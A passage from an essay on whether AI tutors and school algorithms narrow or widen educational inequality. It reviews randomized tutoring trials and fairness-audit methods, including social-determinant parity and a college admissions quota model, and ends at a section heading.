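Oreopoulos and Low ran what is probably the largest and longest trial of an AI tutor in public schools so far, in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. They picked one or two of the three grades in each school at random. For two school years, students in those grades who were behind in math spent their daily remedial sessions on the practice website Khan Academy. Its chatbot tutor, Khanmigo, asks questions and gives hints instead of answers. Students in the other grades kept their usual remedial lessons, which often included other practice software.

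In *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation*, Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues (2026) tested Medly, a tutor for GCSE science, in English secondary schools. For four weeks, half the pupils were supposed to use it for about 30 minutes a week, while the other half revised the same topic for the same time however they liked. Of the 929 pupils who took the first test, 644 took the second.

The third trial, in Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), covered 1,763 students in 12 government-supported schools in Sierra Leone. Teachers in half of the 48 classes used the Gemini chatbot's Guided Learning feature in two of their four weekly math lessons for eight weeks. In those lessons, students worked in pairs, one typing and the other taking notes.

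Researchers usually report the effects of tutoring software in standard deviations, a measure of how spread out students' scores are. A gain of 0.1 moves a student from the middle of the group to about the 54th percentile. The overall gain was 0.06 to 0.08 per school year in Tennessee, 0.33 in England and 0.26 in Sierra Leone. The English pupils took a short test on a topic they had just revised, while the Tennessee students took a broad national one, so those two figures aren't directly comparable.

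| Trial | Less advantaged group | Effect | More advantaged group | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee, per term | Free or reduced-price meals | 0.042 | Other students | 0.037 |
| England | Pupil Premium (extra funding for disadvantaged pupils) | 0.28 | Other pupils | 0.35 |
| Sierra Leone | One standard deviation below average in math at the start | 0.055 | One standard deviation above | 0.445 |

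The Tennessee result suggests a constant gap between richer and poorer students, but the estimate is imprecise. Oreopoulos and Low can rule out only differences larger than about 0.05, which is more than the effect itself, so the poorer students may have gained twice as much as the others or almost nothing. The English trial is also imprecise. Medly raised scores by an average of 2.56 marks out of 35, and the confidence interval for the difference in gains between poorer pupils and the others runs from −2.25 to 3.39 marks. More pupils dropped out of the control group than the Medly group, which could also have distorted the comparison.

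Only the Sierra Leone trial shows a clear difference, and it favors the stronger students. A student who started well below average gained almost nothing. Guided Learning may have slightly harmed seventh graders, since those who used it scored 0.08 lower than those who didn't, while eighth graders gained about 0.35. Google acknowledges that new educational tools often widen gaps and says that better AI alone will not fix this. It gives no results by family income. Poorer students tend to start with lower scores, so a tool that favors strong students will probably also widen the gap between richer and poorer students, though it may help a strong student from a poor family a lot.

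In *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025) tested a similar program in Nigeria. First-year senior secondary students practiced English with Microsoft Copilot for six weeks, and their English improved by 0.23 standard deviations. Students at every starting level benefited, but girls and stronger students gained most, according to the World Bank's *Reproducibility package for From Chalkboards To Chatbots*.

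Other trials measure something close to advantage without measuring income. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares students with and without earlier experience of Python, a programming language. Earlier experience is some indication of preparation, but a student may lack it because her school doesn't teach programming or because she never wanted to learn it.

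A program can widen one gap while narrowing another. All the schools in the Sierra Leone trial were government-supported, so the program could have brought their students closer to those in private schools while the strongest pulled ahead of their classmates. The Tennessee program could have narrowed the district's income gap even if it helped poorer and richer participants equally, because it went only to students who were behind. Suppose half of the poorer students and a fifth of the richer ones attend remedial sessions, and everyone who attends gains 10 points. The poorer group's average then rises by 5 points and the richer group's by 2, so a 20-point gap shrinks to 17.

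### Who uses a tutor when nobody has to

Suppose a tutor raises the score of anyone who uses it by 12 points. Every student has access to it, but 80 percent of richer students and only 30 percent of poorer students use it. The richer group's average rises by 9.6 points and the poorer group's by 3.6, so the gap grows by 6 points even though the tutor works equally well for richer and poorer users.

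Research on earlier resources suggests this worry is realistic. Oreopoulos and Low cite a 2025 study in which advantaged families were more likely to claim optional educational resources. The typical American user of Khan Academy practices for only a few hours a year. Weaker students also seem to gain less from each hour, according to *Computer-assisted learning in the real world* (2026), which Oreopoulos and Low also cite. According to the same study, experiments with extensive training and high usage targets are hard to repeat in ordinary classrooms.

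Encouraging students to use tutoring software doesn't help much. *Access is Not Enough* describes a trial with 355 elementary school students in two American districts, most of them from poor families. The researchers gave some of the students a human tutor to support them while they used an AI reading tutor. The support added only one to four minutes of use a week, and many students never logged on, according to Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026). Oreopoulos and Low report that it also did not raise achievement.

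Students in Tennessee had to do the practice but could choose whether to use the chatbot, Khanmigo. Ninety-six percent of the students in the second year's records messaged it at least once. The typical student messaged it on a third of the days she practiced, and in only 17 percent of the sessions in which she made a mistake. About one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Many of the others were bare answers, clicks on suggested prompts, or replies such as "idk". In January 2026 Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically, but students did not use it noticeably more.

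Students therefore probably learned mainly from the practice. The gain per hour was close to earlier estimates for Khan Academy without a chatbot, and many control students were also using practice software. This weakens the claim that a chatbot gives poor students what private tutors give rich ones, because a good human tutor notices when a student is stuck and doesn't wait to be asked.

Use was much higher where teachers built the tool into lessons. In Sierra Leone, 69 percent of the students in the Gemini classes completed the full 12 hours, and some classes did far more. Monitors at each school charged the devices and fixed technical problems. *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains* reports on another attempt to improve how schools organize practice on Khan Academy, in 83 residential government schools in Uttar Pradesh, India. Sal Khan gives the effect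 there as 0.45 in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. He founded Khan Academy and has an interest in the result, but he also reports the much smaller effect in Tennessee.

These two programs are good evidence that schools in poor areas can use tutoring software well if they have enough staff and support. A district that pays for licenses but not for the adults who make the sessions work may mostly help students who would have practiced anyway.

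### Software for some, teachers for others

One structural worry is that poor schools will get tutoring software while rich schools get human tutors. Intensive human tutoring raises achievement by about 0.3 standard deviations but often costs several thousand dollars per student per year, while the Tennessee program cost about $15. Some students already get no teacher-led remedial lessons. In four of the 18 Tennessee schools, the control sessions consisted entirely of practice software.

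The worry that software will replace human tutors looks partly avoidable, given the prices. Suppose a school has 100 struggling students and $30,000, and a human tutor costs $3,000 per student. The school can tutor 10 students, or it can buy software for all 100 at $15 each and still tutor 9. The software takes only 5% of the budget, so if human tutoring disappears, it is probably because somebody decided the software was enough.

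The trials in Tennessee, England and Sierra Leone compared students within the same schools, so they can't show whether schools cut teaching posts because they have a chatbot. If a school did, students in both groups would lose the teacher, and the difference between the groups might not change. To detect such cuts, researchers would have to compare schools that have the tutor with schools that don't, and follow their staffing for several years.

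Software can also make human tutors better. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google's LearnLM team and the learning platform Eedi studied 165 students in five British secondary schools. They compared text chats written by a human tutor with chats in which a model drafted the messages and a human tutor checked them before sending. Students who had the AI-drafted messages solved 66.2 percent of new problems on later topics, against 60.7 percent for students whose tutors wrote the messages themselves. The main comparison does not separate richer from poorer students, but it suggests that software supervised by an adult need not be a worse substitute for a human tutor.

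J-PAL's *Human-AI Cooperation to Improve Tutoring in the United States* describes an evaluation of AI support for new tutors in a Southern district of over 30,000 students, most of them economically disadvantaged. The tool, Tutor CoPilot, suggests what tutors could say next. Oreopoulos and Low report that it raised students' mastery of a topic by four percentage points and that the least experienced tutors improved most. If poorer schools have less experienced tutors, a tool like this could help those schools most without replacing the tutors.

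### Whose curriculum and language

Some of the chatbot's help depends on knowledge that students may not have. In bell hooks's example of the college class where white men speak most, the professor also teaches mainly books by "great white men". A tutor that helped every student equally well with that reading list would leave the choice of books unquestioned. Math seems less affected by this problem, though a tutor still has to explain it in some language and with examples the student recognizes.

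For *Do Teachers Dream of GenAI Widening Educational (In)equality?*, Xiao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 teachers, ten each from the United States, South Africa and Taiwan. South Africa has 12 official languages, and most of the AI tools in its schools come from the United States. Developers have far less text in the Traditional characters used in Taiwan's schools than in Simplified Chinese. The teachers expected generative AI to help students who lacked resources at home, but they also worried about overreliance and about tools that push out local languages. They said they couldn't fix unequal equipment or poor training alone.

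These interviews were about lessons on AI, and the researchers sought out teachers interested in inequality, so the answers can't show how common the worries are. The Sierra Leone trial tested one of those worries more directly. Students who scored low on an English reading test beforehand gained about as much from Gemini as those who scored higher. But teachers wrote starter prompts that told Gemini the grade and the country, and a weak reader could share a screen with a better one. A student using a chatbot alone at home would have neither kind of help.

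The software's estimates of what a student knows may also be worse for poorer pupils. Dang and colleagues audited models on Eedi and found that they predicted the answers of pupils on free meals slightly less accurately. If such errors give a pupil problems that are too easy or too hard, she will learn less from each session, though nobody has measured how much less.

### What students give in return

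A chatbot tutor stores what students type. The Sierra Leone trial produced 113,344 messages, and researchers in Tennessee could match 94,485 student messages to the exercises students were working on. Researchers know how little the Tennessee students talked to Khanmigo only because of these records. About 9 percent of the messages had nothing to do with math, including jokes and requests for raps. A school that scanned such records for threats would face false alarms like those Gaggle produced in Lawrence.

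Families did not all have the same chance to refuse. In Sierra Leone, the researchers obtained consent from parents and agreement from students, and removed identifying details before analyzing the conversations. In England, head teachers consented to the Medly trial. Harrison and colleagues defend this by arguing that asking each parent can bias a study, because some kinds of family are less likely to reply. That is a good reason in research, but would be a weak one for collecting the same data every year.

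*From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* warns that language models can memorize personal information and later reveal it in response to certain prompts. No such leak appears in the reports of the trials described here. A structural critic would still point out that a family with a private tutor can turn down the school's software and lose little, while a family without one has to choose between tutoring and privacy. A district could reduce the privacy risk by forbidding the vendor to train models on students' messages and requiring it to delete them at the end of the year.

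### Whether access is justice

Madaio and colleagues describe a circular argument for buying educational technology. Schools test students, find gaps between groups, and buy personalized software to close them. Then they test again, find gaps, and buy more, without anyone having to ask why the groups arrived with unequal schooling. Madaio and colleagues trace this to a view of justice as fair distribution, which they, like Young, consider too narrow. Still, they call equal access "an important first step" and accept that some educational technologies help some learners.

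Work with poor schools supports part of their case. Kuskova, Howell and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Human-Centered Approach to Ethical AI Education in Underresourced Secondary Schools* that access to AI tools alone doesn't produce fair results. They built a course on responsible AI for 12 American high schools that serve many low-income students. University students led weekly discussions and marked the work, and 97.8 percent of the nearly 180 students finished, a striking contrast with AI tutors that many students never open. The study has no control group, and its other results come from surveys, so it can't show that the university students' involvement caused the high completion rate.

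The reply is that poor students need help now, whatever caused the gap. Suppose the tutor would add 10 points to every student's score, and a district refuses it for its poorest schools on structural grounds while richer families buy it. The richer students' average rises from 60 to 70 while the poorer students' stays at 40, so the gap grows from 20 points to 30. The refusal hurts the students it was meant to protect. This argument resembles Delpit's about mainstream English, and it is just as strong if the tool works and would not replace something better.

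Madaio and colleagues could answer that unequal funding creates the choice between software and nothing. They would be right, but a student whose school has no human tutors still faces that choice this year. A sounder policy is for districts to offer poor schools tutoring software that has been shown to help, without counting the purchase as a remedy for unequal staffing. The case for offering software is much weaker when it hasn't been shown to help, since students lose little without it.

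### Results that would change the argument

The claim that access doesn't guarantee justice is about what justice requires, so no trial could refute it. A trial could provide evidence against the stronger claim that tutoring software reproduces inequality even when it works equally well for everyone. The strongest evidence would be a narrowing achievement gap in ordinary schools, with poorer students gaining about twice as much as richer ones. The narrowing would have to last for a year or more and show up on a test that the tutor's maker didn't write, and the number of teachers in the poorer schools could not fall. Critics could still object to the curriculum or the data collection, but they could no longer say that the tutor preserves the achievement gap.

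The case for giving poorer students access to tutoring software would be seriously weakened if a large trial found that they gained little or nothing from it, even when schools made time for the software and staff supported its use. It would also be seriously weakened if schools with the software employed fewer teachers a few years later than similar schools without it. If poorer students gained less than richer ones, that would weaken the claim that tutoring software closes gaps, but it wouldn't justify withholding the software from poorer students. The Tennessee trial is already some evidence against the idea that a chatbot adds much to ordinary practice software.

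Existing trials are mostly too small to settle this. If a trial assigns individual students at random and half of them are poor, the difference between the two groups' gains has twice the standard error, or typical chance error, of the overall gain:

standard error of overall gain = 2σ / √N

standard error of difference = √(2 × (2σ / √(N/2))²) = 4σ / √N

Here N is the number of students and σ is the standard deviation of their scores. Halving a standard error takes four times as many students, so measuring the difference as precisely as the overall gain takes four times the sample. Pupil Premium pupils were a minority in the Medly trial, which raises the required sample further. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference half as large as Medly's overall effect, Harrison and colleagues would have needed roughly 6,400 pupils, about ten times as many as they had.

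## Measuring structural injustice with data

A school district can look up its graduation gap, but its records contain no measure of structural injustice. Defenders of parity audits can raise the stronger objection that a tool can pass or fail an audit, whereas a critic can accuse any tool used in an unjust society of reproducing injustice. If no evidence could refute that accusation, it does not help a district choose between two products.

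Some structural arguments do have this fault. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman holds that relying on evidence that reflects a past injustice is morally troubling because it compounds the injustice. Loi and colleagues point out that her account counts against both of their imaginary policing tools, the one that predicts crime from old records and the one with evenly spread cameras. Segregation and underfunded schools helped determine where crime happens, so police who follow either tool add to the burden on the same neighborhoods.

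Loi and colleagues' own test asks whether evidence would still be useful if the relevant injustice were gone, and evidence can pass or fail it. They argue that many causes work the same way in any society. For instance, a student who can't add fractions will have trouble with algebra however fair the schools are, so a quiz on fractions would pass the test. They therefore think a critic would go too far in objecting that segregation affects everything, so nobody can imagine it gone while the rest of society stays the same.

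### Claims that evidence could refute

Loi and colleagues' test covers the evidence behind a flag, but critics usually make claims about a tool's effects. *Artificial Intelligence in a Structurally Unjust Society* (2022) treats AI bias as structural injustice when AI systems interact with other social factors to exacerbate existing inequalities. A claim that a tool exacerbates an inequality is false if the inequality would have been at least as bad without the tool.

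Suppose a critic says that a dropout predictor reproduces injustice at five poor high schools. If she means only that the schools are still poor, no evidence about the software could refute her. She could instead claim that officials leave more counseling jobs unfilled at those schools because they can point to the software. Researchers could test this by comparing vacancies in similar districts that bought the software in different years. If vacancies changed by the same amount with and without it, she would be wrong about the software, even if the schools were just as poor.

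Data cannot show that unfilled jobs are unjust, because that is a moral judgment. But parity audits also depend on moral judgments, since somebody has to decide whether false alarms or missed students matter more.

The critic should also say in advance what would count as a difference. *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* (Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to audits of decisions about people in different places, such as loans or public services. The auditor pairs people who are alike in the respects that should matter. A pair counts against the system if the person who gets the worse outcome lives in the area with the larger share of a protected group, such as a racial minority.

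Chance produces some of these pairs even in a fair system, and how many depends on who lives where. The auditor therefore simulates fair decisions for the same population and flags the real system only if its score would be unusual among the simulated ones. Jafta and colleagues tried this on simulated cities of 800 people, where they knew which systems were fair. They aimed for a false positive rate of 5 percent. An audit that treated every regional difference as suspect wrongly flagged 15.9 percent of the fair systems, and one that used a threshold borrowed from another population flagged up to 21 percent. Calibrating each audit to its own population brought the rate to between 3.4 and 6.2 percent.

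The tradeoff was low sensitivity. The calibrated audit caught only 22.4 percent of the unfair systems in the main test, so a clean result would be weak evidence that a system is fair. Jafta and colleagues also warn that flagging a system does not prove a mechanism of discrimination.

The auditor must also state, before seeing any outcomes, which regional differences a fair system may show. If she allows none, the effects of a local job market will look like discrimination, but if she allows any pattern, the audit will miss the effects of segregation. Suppose a former mining town loses students at twice the rate of the rest of its state. State officials may call that a fact about the town, while a structural critic would call it the injustice the audit should measure. More data will not settle this disagreement, but if both sides have to write down their answers first, neither can adjust them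 to suit the result.

Claims about schools also require data from enough schools. *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It* (2026), a paper on models of how students learn, recommends calculating uncertainty at the level of the real sampling unit, such as the school. Data on 5,000 students from five high schools may therefore be closer to five observations than to 5,000. The paper also recommends checking separately whether a model predicts well and whether students end up better off, because a smaller predicted gap does not ensure better outcomes.

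### What the existing metrics leave out

Kasirzadeh (2022) argues in *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice* that fairness metrics leave out structural injustice, in Iris Marion Young's sense, because they rest on theories of distributive justice, which concern who gets what. In one of her examples, Mandy applies for a loan. An auditor can check whether the lender makes more mistakes about people like Mandy than about others, but the check does not cover the conditions that shaped her finances before she applied.

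Kasirzadeh wants to keep distributive justice and treats structural injustice as a complement to it. She also adopts Young's idea of forward-looking responsibility, which depends on people's power, privilege, interest and collective ability, or how readily they can act together. For example, a company that sells dropout software has little power over school budgets, but it decides whether its dashboard shows anything about the school. Kasirzadeh also calls for a more precise notion of structural injustice, so the demand for clearer claims also comes from someone who supports the structural approach.

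*What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) takes the opposite view, that fairness metrics are supposed to capture structural injustice, although researchers have not made this clear. But it uses the term only for what analysts can evaluate from a decision system's own data, and it excludes questions of procedure. Under this narrow definition, unequal false alarms could count as structural injustice, but a shortage of counselors would not count unless it was recorded. McConvey and colleagues, who tested score repairs with data from an Ontario college, say they do not claim that fairness metrics reveal structural injustice.

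### Social determinants

The obvious remedy is to record the shortage. Tang, Kasirzadeh and colleagues argued at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning that researchers should do this by measuring structural injustice through social determinants, which are conditions of places and institutions that shape the outcomes of everyone in them.

A variable must meet three conditions to count as a social determinant:

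- It describes a context, such as a neighborhood, school or jurisdiction, so everyone in that context has the same value.
- It varies between contexts largely because of social forces, such as the way governments allocate money.
- If analysts calculate it by adding up or averaging individuals, the boundaries of the groups come from outside and do not depend on the characteristics of the people inside them.

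Tang and colleagues apply the conditions to five variables.

| Variable | Condition it fails | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| School funding per pupil in a zip code area | None | Social determinant |
| Racial make-up of a zip code area | None | Social determinant |
| Racial make-up of a redlined district | Third (outside boundaries) | Proxy for a sensitive attribute |
| Zip code | Second (social forces) | Not a social determinant |
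| Applicant's race | First (context) | Sensitive attribute |

A sensitive attribute is a personal characteristic, such as race or sex, that law or ethics protects from discrimination. A zip code is a postal label, though it can stand in for real conditions such as air quality. Tang and colleagues note that a government can improve the school funding within a zip code, but nobody can improve the zip code itself. The racial make-up of a redlined district differs as a measure from that of a zip code because the federal officials who drew the redlining maps used residents' race to set the boundaries, while postal officials did not.

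This last distinction causes a problem in education. American districts can draw school attendance boundaries however they like, as Eynon and Gillani note. Suppose a district drew a line to keep Black children out of one high school. The line would be a plain case of structural injustice, but an auditor who followed the table would not count the racial make-up of the school's zone as a social determinant, because it fails the third condition. School funding would still count, because it is not an average of students' characteristics. An auditor should therefore examine the boundaries as well as the conditions inside them.

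Two people of the same race and sex can live under very different conditions. Tang and colleagues grouped areas of California by an index of deprivation and compared the incomes of African American women. The median was $38,000 a year in the least deprived areas, $23,800 in the middle group and $18,800 in the most deprived. The comparison is partly circular, because low income is part of the socioeconomic disadvantage that the index measures. Even so, an audit that compared only races and sexes would treat all these women as one group. The Adult dataset, a standard benchmark for fairness research, contains no addresses, so researchers who use it can't study such differences.

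### A college with a quota

Tang and colleagues use a model of college admissions to argue that ignoring place can do harm. In the model, applicants come from a rich region or a poor one, and applicants from an under-represented minority are more likely than majority applicants to come from the poor one. Applicants from the rich region are better prepared on the whole, but within each region preparation does not differ by race.

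A selective college has fewer places than applicants and reserves some for the minority. The size of the quota is η (eta), the number of times the minority's proportional share that the college sets aside. Call the overall admission rate r, the number of minority applicants m and the number of majority applicants M. The minority's proportional share is r × m places, so the quota is η × r × m, and:

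minority admission rate = η × r

The majority gets the remaining places, r × (m + M) − η × r × m. Dividing by M gives:

majority admission rate = r × [1 + (1 − η) × m / M]

The overall rate cancels out when one rate is divided by the other:

minority rate / majority rate = η / [1 + (1 − η) × m / M]

Suppose 200 minority and 800 majority applicants compete for 100 places, so the overall admission rate r is 10 percent. The minority's proportional share is 20 places, and with η = 2 the college reserves 40. It admits 40 of 200 minority applicants, or 20 percent, and 60 of 800 majority applicants, or 7.5 percent. The minority admission rate is therefore 2.67 times the majority rate. With η = 3 it would be 6 times the majority rate.

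The ratio is the right-hand side of the condition in Tang and colleagues' theorem. Majority applicants from the poor region need a higher score than minority applicants from the rich region unless the following holds for at least one score:

share of rich-region applicants who reach the score / share of poor-region applicants who reach it ≥ 2.67

These majority applicants live in the same poor region as many minority applicants, with the same underfunded schools, but they are not eligible for the reserved places. They also compete with majority applicants from the rich region for fewer open places.

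Tang and colleagues call it a paradox that the same quota becomes more likely to create a new injustice as the regions become more equal. The left-hand side of the condition depends on the gap between the regions. A wide gap makes the condition easier to meet, so the harm is easier to avoid when structural injustice is severe.

### What the paradox depends on

The proof by Tang and colleagues assumes that the college admits each group at the same rate in both regions. In the example, that means 20 percent of minority applicants and 7.5 percent of majority applicants from each region. The quota does not require this, because it fixes only the total number of places for each group.

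| | Poor region | Rich region | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority applicants admitted | 28 of 140 | 12 of 60 | 40 of 200 |
| Majority applicants admitted | 24 of 320 | 36 of 480 | 60 of 800 |

Majority applicants from the poor region therefore compete only with one another. As their region falls further behind, their cut-off drops relative to everyone else's, which protects them.

A college could instead set the same cut-off for every member of a group, wherever they live. Suppose, for example, that scores in each region follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100 and a maximum of 800, and that the poor region averages 500.

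| Rich region's average | Rule | Cut-off for majority, poor region | Cut-off for minority, rich region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 550 | Equal rates in both regions | 644 | 634 |
| 580 | Equal rates in both regions | 644 | 664 |
| 550 | One cut-off per group | 678 | 601 |
| 580 | One cut-off per group | 702 | 614 |

With equal rates, the harm disappears when the regions grow further apart, as Tang and colleagues conclude. With one cut-off per group, the harm occurs in both cases and grows with the gap. The college would admit 12 majority applicants from the poor region in the milder case and 7 in the more severe one, compared with 24 under equal rates. The paradox therefore depends on the equal-rates step, but even without that step, a quota based on race alone can seriously harm poor majority applicants. Under the more familiar rule of one cut-off per group, it harms them most when regions are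 most unequal.

The theorem's condition is necessary for avoiding the harm, but the first row shows that it is not sufficient. When the rich region's average is 550, its applicants reach the top score of 800 about 4.6 times as often as applicants from the poor region, well above 2.67. The majority applicants from the poor region still face the higher cut-off.

The assumption that race makes no difference within a region affects the interpretation of the result even more. Tang and colleagues adopt it to reject the idea that race determines learning ability, and they acknowledge that it leaves out discrimination within a region or school. If teachers in the rich region mark minority students down, as the experiment on second-grade writing suggests some teachers do, a lower cut-off for those students may partly correct for the marking. Both applicants in the comparison would then have faced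 a disadvantage, but the model includes only one of those disadvantages.

American colleges can't use such a quota, because the Supreme Court ruled against racial quotas in 1978 and effectively ended race-conscious admissions in 2023. Tang and colleagues also model top-percentage plans, such as the Texas rule that admits students in the top tenth of their high school class, which move places from the rich region to the poor one without considering race. In the example with averages of 500 and 550, a single cut-off would admit about 26 applicants from the poor region, and a plan that took the top tenth of each region would admit 46. The number of minority applicants admitted would rise only from about 16 to 20, half the number admitted under the quota. A college that cares about both race and region can't rely on a quota or a percentage plan alone.

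### Social determinant parity

Tang and colleagues propose a counterpart to independence, the criterion of equal flagging rates, which they call social determinant parity. It compares a tool's predictions or outcomes across levels of a social determinant instead of across races. They give no formula, but for a dropout predictor it could take this form, where S is the funding level of the student's school:

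Pr(D = 1 | S = low) = Pr(D = 1 | S = high)

If used as a target, this would have the same main fault as independence wherever poorly funded schools lose more students. It makes more sense as a diagnosis, and Tang and colleagues say that auditing has to come before any repair.

They also suggest tracking outcome gaps over time, which comes closer to testing a structural claim. Suppose 30 percent of students at a state's poorest schools fail to graduate, compared with 10 percent elsewhere. Three years after the state buys the software, the figures are 30 and 8 percent. The gap has grown from 20 to 22 percentage points, even though the software's flags may satisfy any parity criterion. To find out whether the software contributed, researchers would need to compare these schools with similar ones that did not use it.

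Breaking results down by place can also reveal gaps that an overall comparison hides. Tang and colleagues trained models to predict people's incomes from census data, then adjusted them to satisfy independence between races. For one model, the adjustment cut the largest gap in rates between races from 14 to 2.5 percentage points. They then calculated the rates separately for areas with different levels of deprivation.

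| Area deprivation | African American | White | Asian | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 72.5% | 69.8% | 68.1% | 4.4 points |
| Middle | 62.5% | 60.0% | 53.6% | 8.9 points |
| High | 50.4% | 51.7% | 41.9% | 9.8 points |

At every level of deprivation, the model gave the favorable prediction to a smaller share of Asian residents than of any other group. The overall gap was small, probably because more Asian residents live in less deprived areas, where everyone's chances of a favorable prediction are better. Adding the deprivation index to the model's inputs did not reliably help, so it does not replace comparing groups within each level of deprivation.

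Tang and colleagues warn of "proxy laundering," in which an organization uses a social determinant as a legal stand-in for race. A college that can't consider race, for example, might give extra weight to an average income figure chosen because it tracks race closely. They recommend checking how strongly each determinant correlates with race and recalculating the determinant with different boundaries. Unless there is a documented justification, they would also limit determinants to auditing and forbid their use in decisions about individuals. The Wisconsin model based only on students' surroundings could meet this last rule if the state used it to choose schools for extra staff, but not if the state used it to label students.

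### Two replies from computer scientists

One of two objections that Tang and colleagues answer is that a social determinant is technically just another sensitive attribute. On this view, researchers could treat rich and poor districts as different settings and use existing methods for making a model work equally well across settings. Tang and colleagues reply that those methods aim to make a model robust to differences between places, whereas their own goal is to identify the conditions that create the differences.

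The objection is right that social determinant parity has the same mathematical form as independence, with school funding in place of race. But officials can respond to a bad result by raising a school's funding, whereas they can't change students' race.

The other objection comes from researchers who use causal models, which represent causes as arrows between variables. They could say that an arrow from race to education already includes the effects of neighborhoods. Tang and colleagues reply that estimating this arrow's effect means asking what would have happened if a student's race had been different, which does not show what would have happened if her school had had more money. Some models include the neighborhood as a step between race and the outcome, treating it as a fixed consequence of race. But a neighborhood problem such as pollution harms everyone who lives near it and was not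 caused by any resident's race.

Standard causal methods also usually assume that a change to one person leaves others unaffected. This assumption fails in Young's suburbs, where each family that moves in changes the schools for the families around it. Tang and colleagues think the two approaches can work together, but they don't provide a causal model that combines them.

### Structure as connections

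In the doctoral thesis *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Graz University of Technology, Austria), Ferrara (2026) uses "structural" for any setting where relationships between people or things shape the outcome, such as social networks and rankings. The thesis is not mainly about school funding or housing policy.

One study in the thesis examines software that recommends new connections on a social network. Such software tends to suggest people who are already well connected or close by in the network, which over time makes popular people more central and can leave minority groups more isolated. A course platform that suggested study partners could have the same effect. If it recommended classmates whom a student's friends already worked with, students from the high school that sent the most people to the college would quickly find one another, while a student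 who came alone would get few suggestions. Each suggestion might be sensible, and nobody would have intended the result.

Researchers can simulate this step by step, and it is close to Young's idea that ordinary choices can combine into a disadvantage. But an audit of the network could clear the platform at a college that had cut its tutoring center.

The statistical half of the thesis is useful for any audit. Ferrara objects to reporting a single number for each group because the estimate may be mostly noise when the group is small. The thesis proposes a formal test that takes group size into account and marks a "no-power zone", where there is too little data to establish unfairness. The 42 students in the Ontario test data whose gender was recorded as unknown would probably fall into this zone unless the gap was very large.

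Ferrara and colleagues also test whether a model that gives groups equal results reaches them in the same way. Suppose a model raises Black students' predicted risk because of past suspensions and lowers it by the same amount because of where they live. It could flag them at the same rate as white students, but for different reasons. To detect this, the researchers calculate how much each fact about a person contributed to the prediction, then train a second model to predict the person's group from those contributions. If it does better than chance, the original model is treating the groups differently.

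### Whether a new metric repeats the old mistake

Critical theorists have reason to distrust these proposals. Madaio and colleagues quote the complaint by Hanna and colleagues that parity criteria turn race into a "mathematically comparable form" and so deny the hierarchy that produced it. A deprivation index could similarly hide how places became deprived. Two neighborhoods may have the same score, one because banks refused loans there and the other because its only mine closed, although the first may have a claim to repair that the second does not. A state could also put social determinant parity on a dashboard and adjust the flags until the numbers matched, without changing the schools.

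Eynon and Gillani share the worry that researchers will ask only about what they can measure. In their study of school reviews, parents at richer, whiter schools with higher test scores were more likely to write about "special needs". Critics of American special education disagree about whether it separates disadvantaged students from others or gives too few of them the help they need. The finding supports neither side, because word counts do not show what the parents meant. Eynon and Gillani also ask whether companies and officials will co-opt critical research for their own aims, and whether researchers are being "duped" by the magic of AI.

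They still conclude that computational methods are worth pursuing, partly because policy makers and data scientists value the evidence these methods produce. Without measures of structural conditions, officials have only the numbers they already have, which in American schools are mostly test scores.

The best reply to the critics is to let the people affected help decide what to measure and how to use the results. Eynon and Gillani describe a project in which researchers do this with a large American school district to redraw attendance boundaries. The researchers use algorithms to generate alternative maps, some of which might reduce segregation without making journeys to school much longer. Families comment on the maps and on what matters to them, and the researchers use the answers in the next round. They give extra weight to groups that usually go unheard and knock on doors to reach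 them, because privileged parents tend to dominate public meetings about boundaries. The project was still under way at the time of writing, so it is not evidence that such maps get adopted.

Some families from marginalized groups, whom earlier research suggests integration would help most, had doubts about it. Many worried about losing specialized programs at their current schools, and some thought the district should aim for more equal resources instead. The researchers learned this by reading what the families had written. A segregation index would have missed these objections and counted a more integrated map as an improvement.

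## Deciding whether to change, restrict or refuse a tool

A district that concludes its software is harming students can ask the vendor to repair it, limit what staff do with the results, spend the money on schools instead, give families and teachers control over the design, or stop using it. Different people have the power to do each. Young held that responsibility for an injustice depends partly on power, so anyone who assesses a tool should also work out who can act on the conclusion.

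### Who can act

Lawrence, Kansas, has tried several responses to complaints about its message scanner, Gaggle, including changing the settings to reduce alerts about homework and art. A district can usually repair a tool only through its settings, because the vendor controls everything else. Repair is a good response when better software would avoid the mistake, such as flagging a photography assignment for nudity. Better software would not have fixed England's 2020 grades, because the main fault was the aim of making results look like those of earlier years.

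Lawrence also agreed to exempt student journalists, though students allege in their lawsuit that it never did. A restriction like this is often the quickest response, since a superintendent can order it without the vendor's consent. The schools in Racine used dropout scores to choose students for a program with a separate classroom. They could have stopped doing that and kept using the scores to offer tutoring. But a restriction works only if staff follow it, and families need some way to check that they do. State law can also limit a school's discretion. A principal in Tennessee who would rather handle a violent joke herself may still have to report it to the police.

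Moving money from individual students to schools usually takes a legislature or a governor. Wisconsin's education department asked for $20 million for struggling districts in 2011 and didn't get it. Federal law already does a little of this. Under the Every Student Succeeds Act of 2015, states have to identify high schools where a third or more of the students fail to graduate, and set aside some of their federal money to improve those schools. This doesn't require scoring individual students. But the rule has a cut-off too, and a school that graduates 70 percent of its students, like the five in Wisconsin, would narrowly miss being identified unless it qualified on other grounds.

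Whoever introduced a tool can generally withdraw it. Wisconsin's department did so by letter, and the British government abandoned the calculated grades four days after students received them. Families and teachers rarely control a tool's design. In the project to redraw attendance boundaries, families' comments shape the maps, but the district decides whether to adopt one.

### Design justice and the limits of participation

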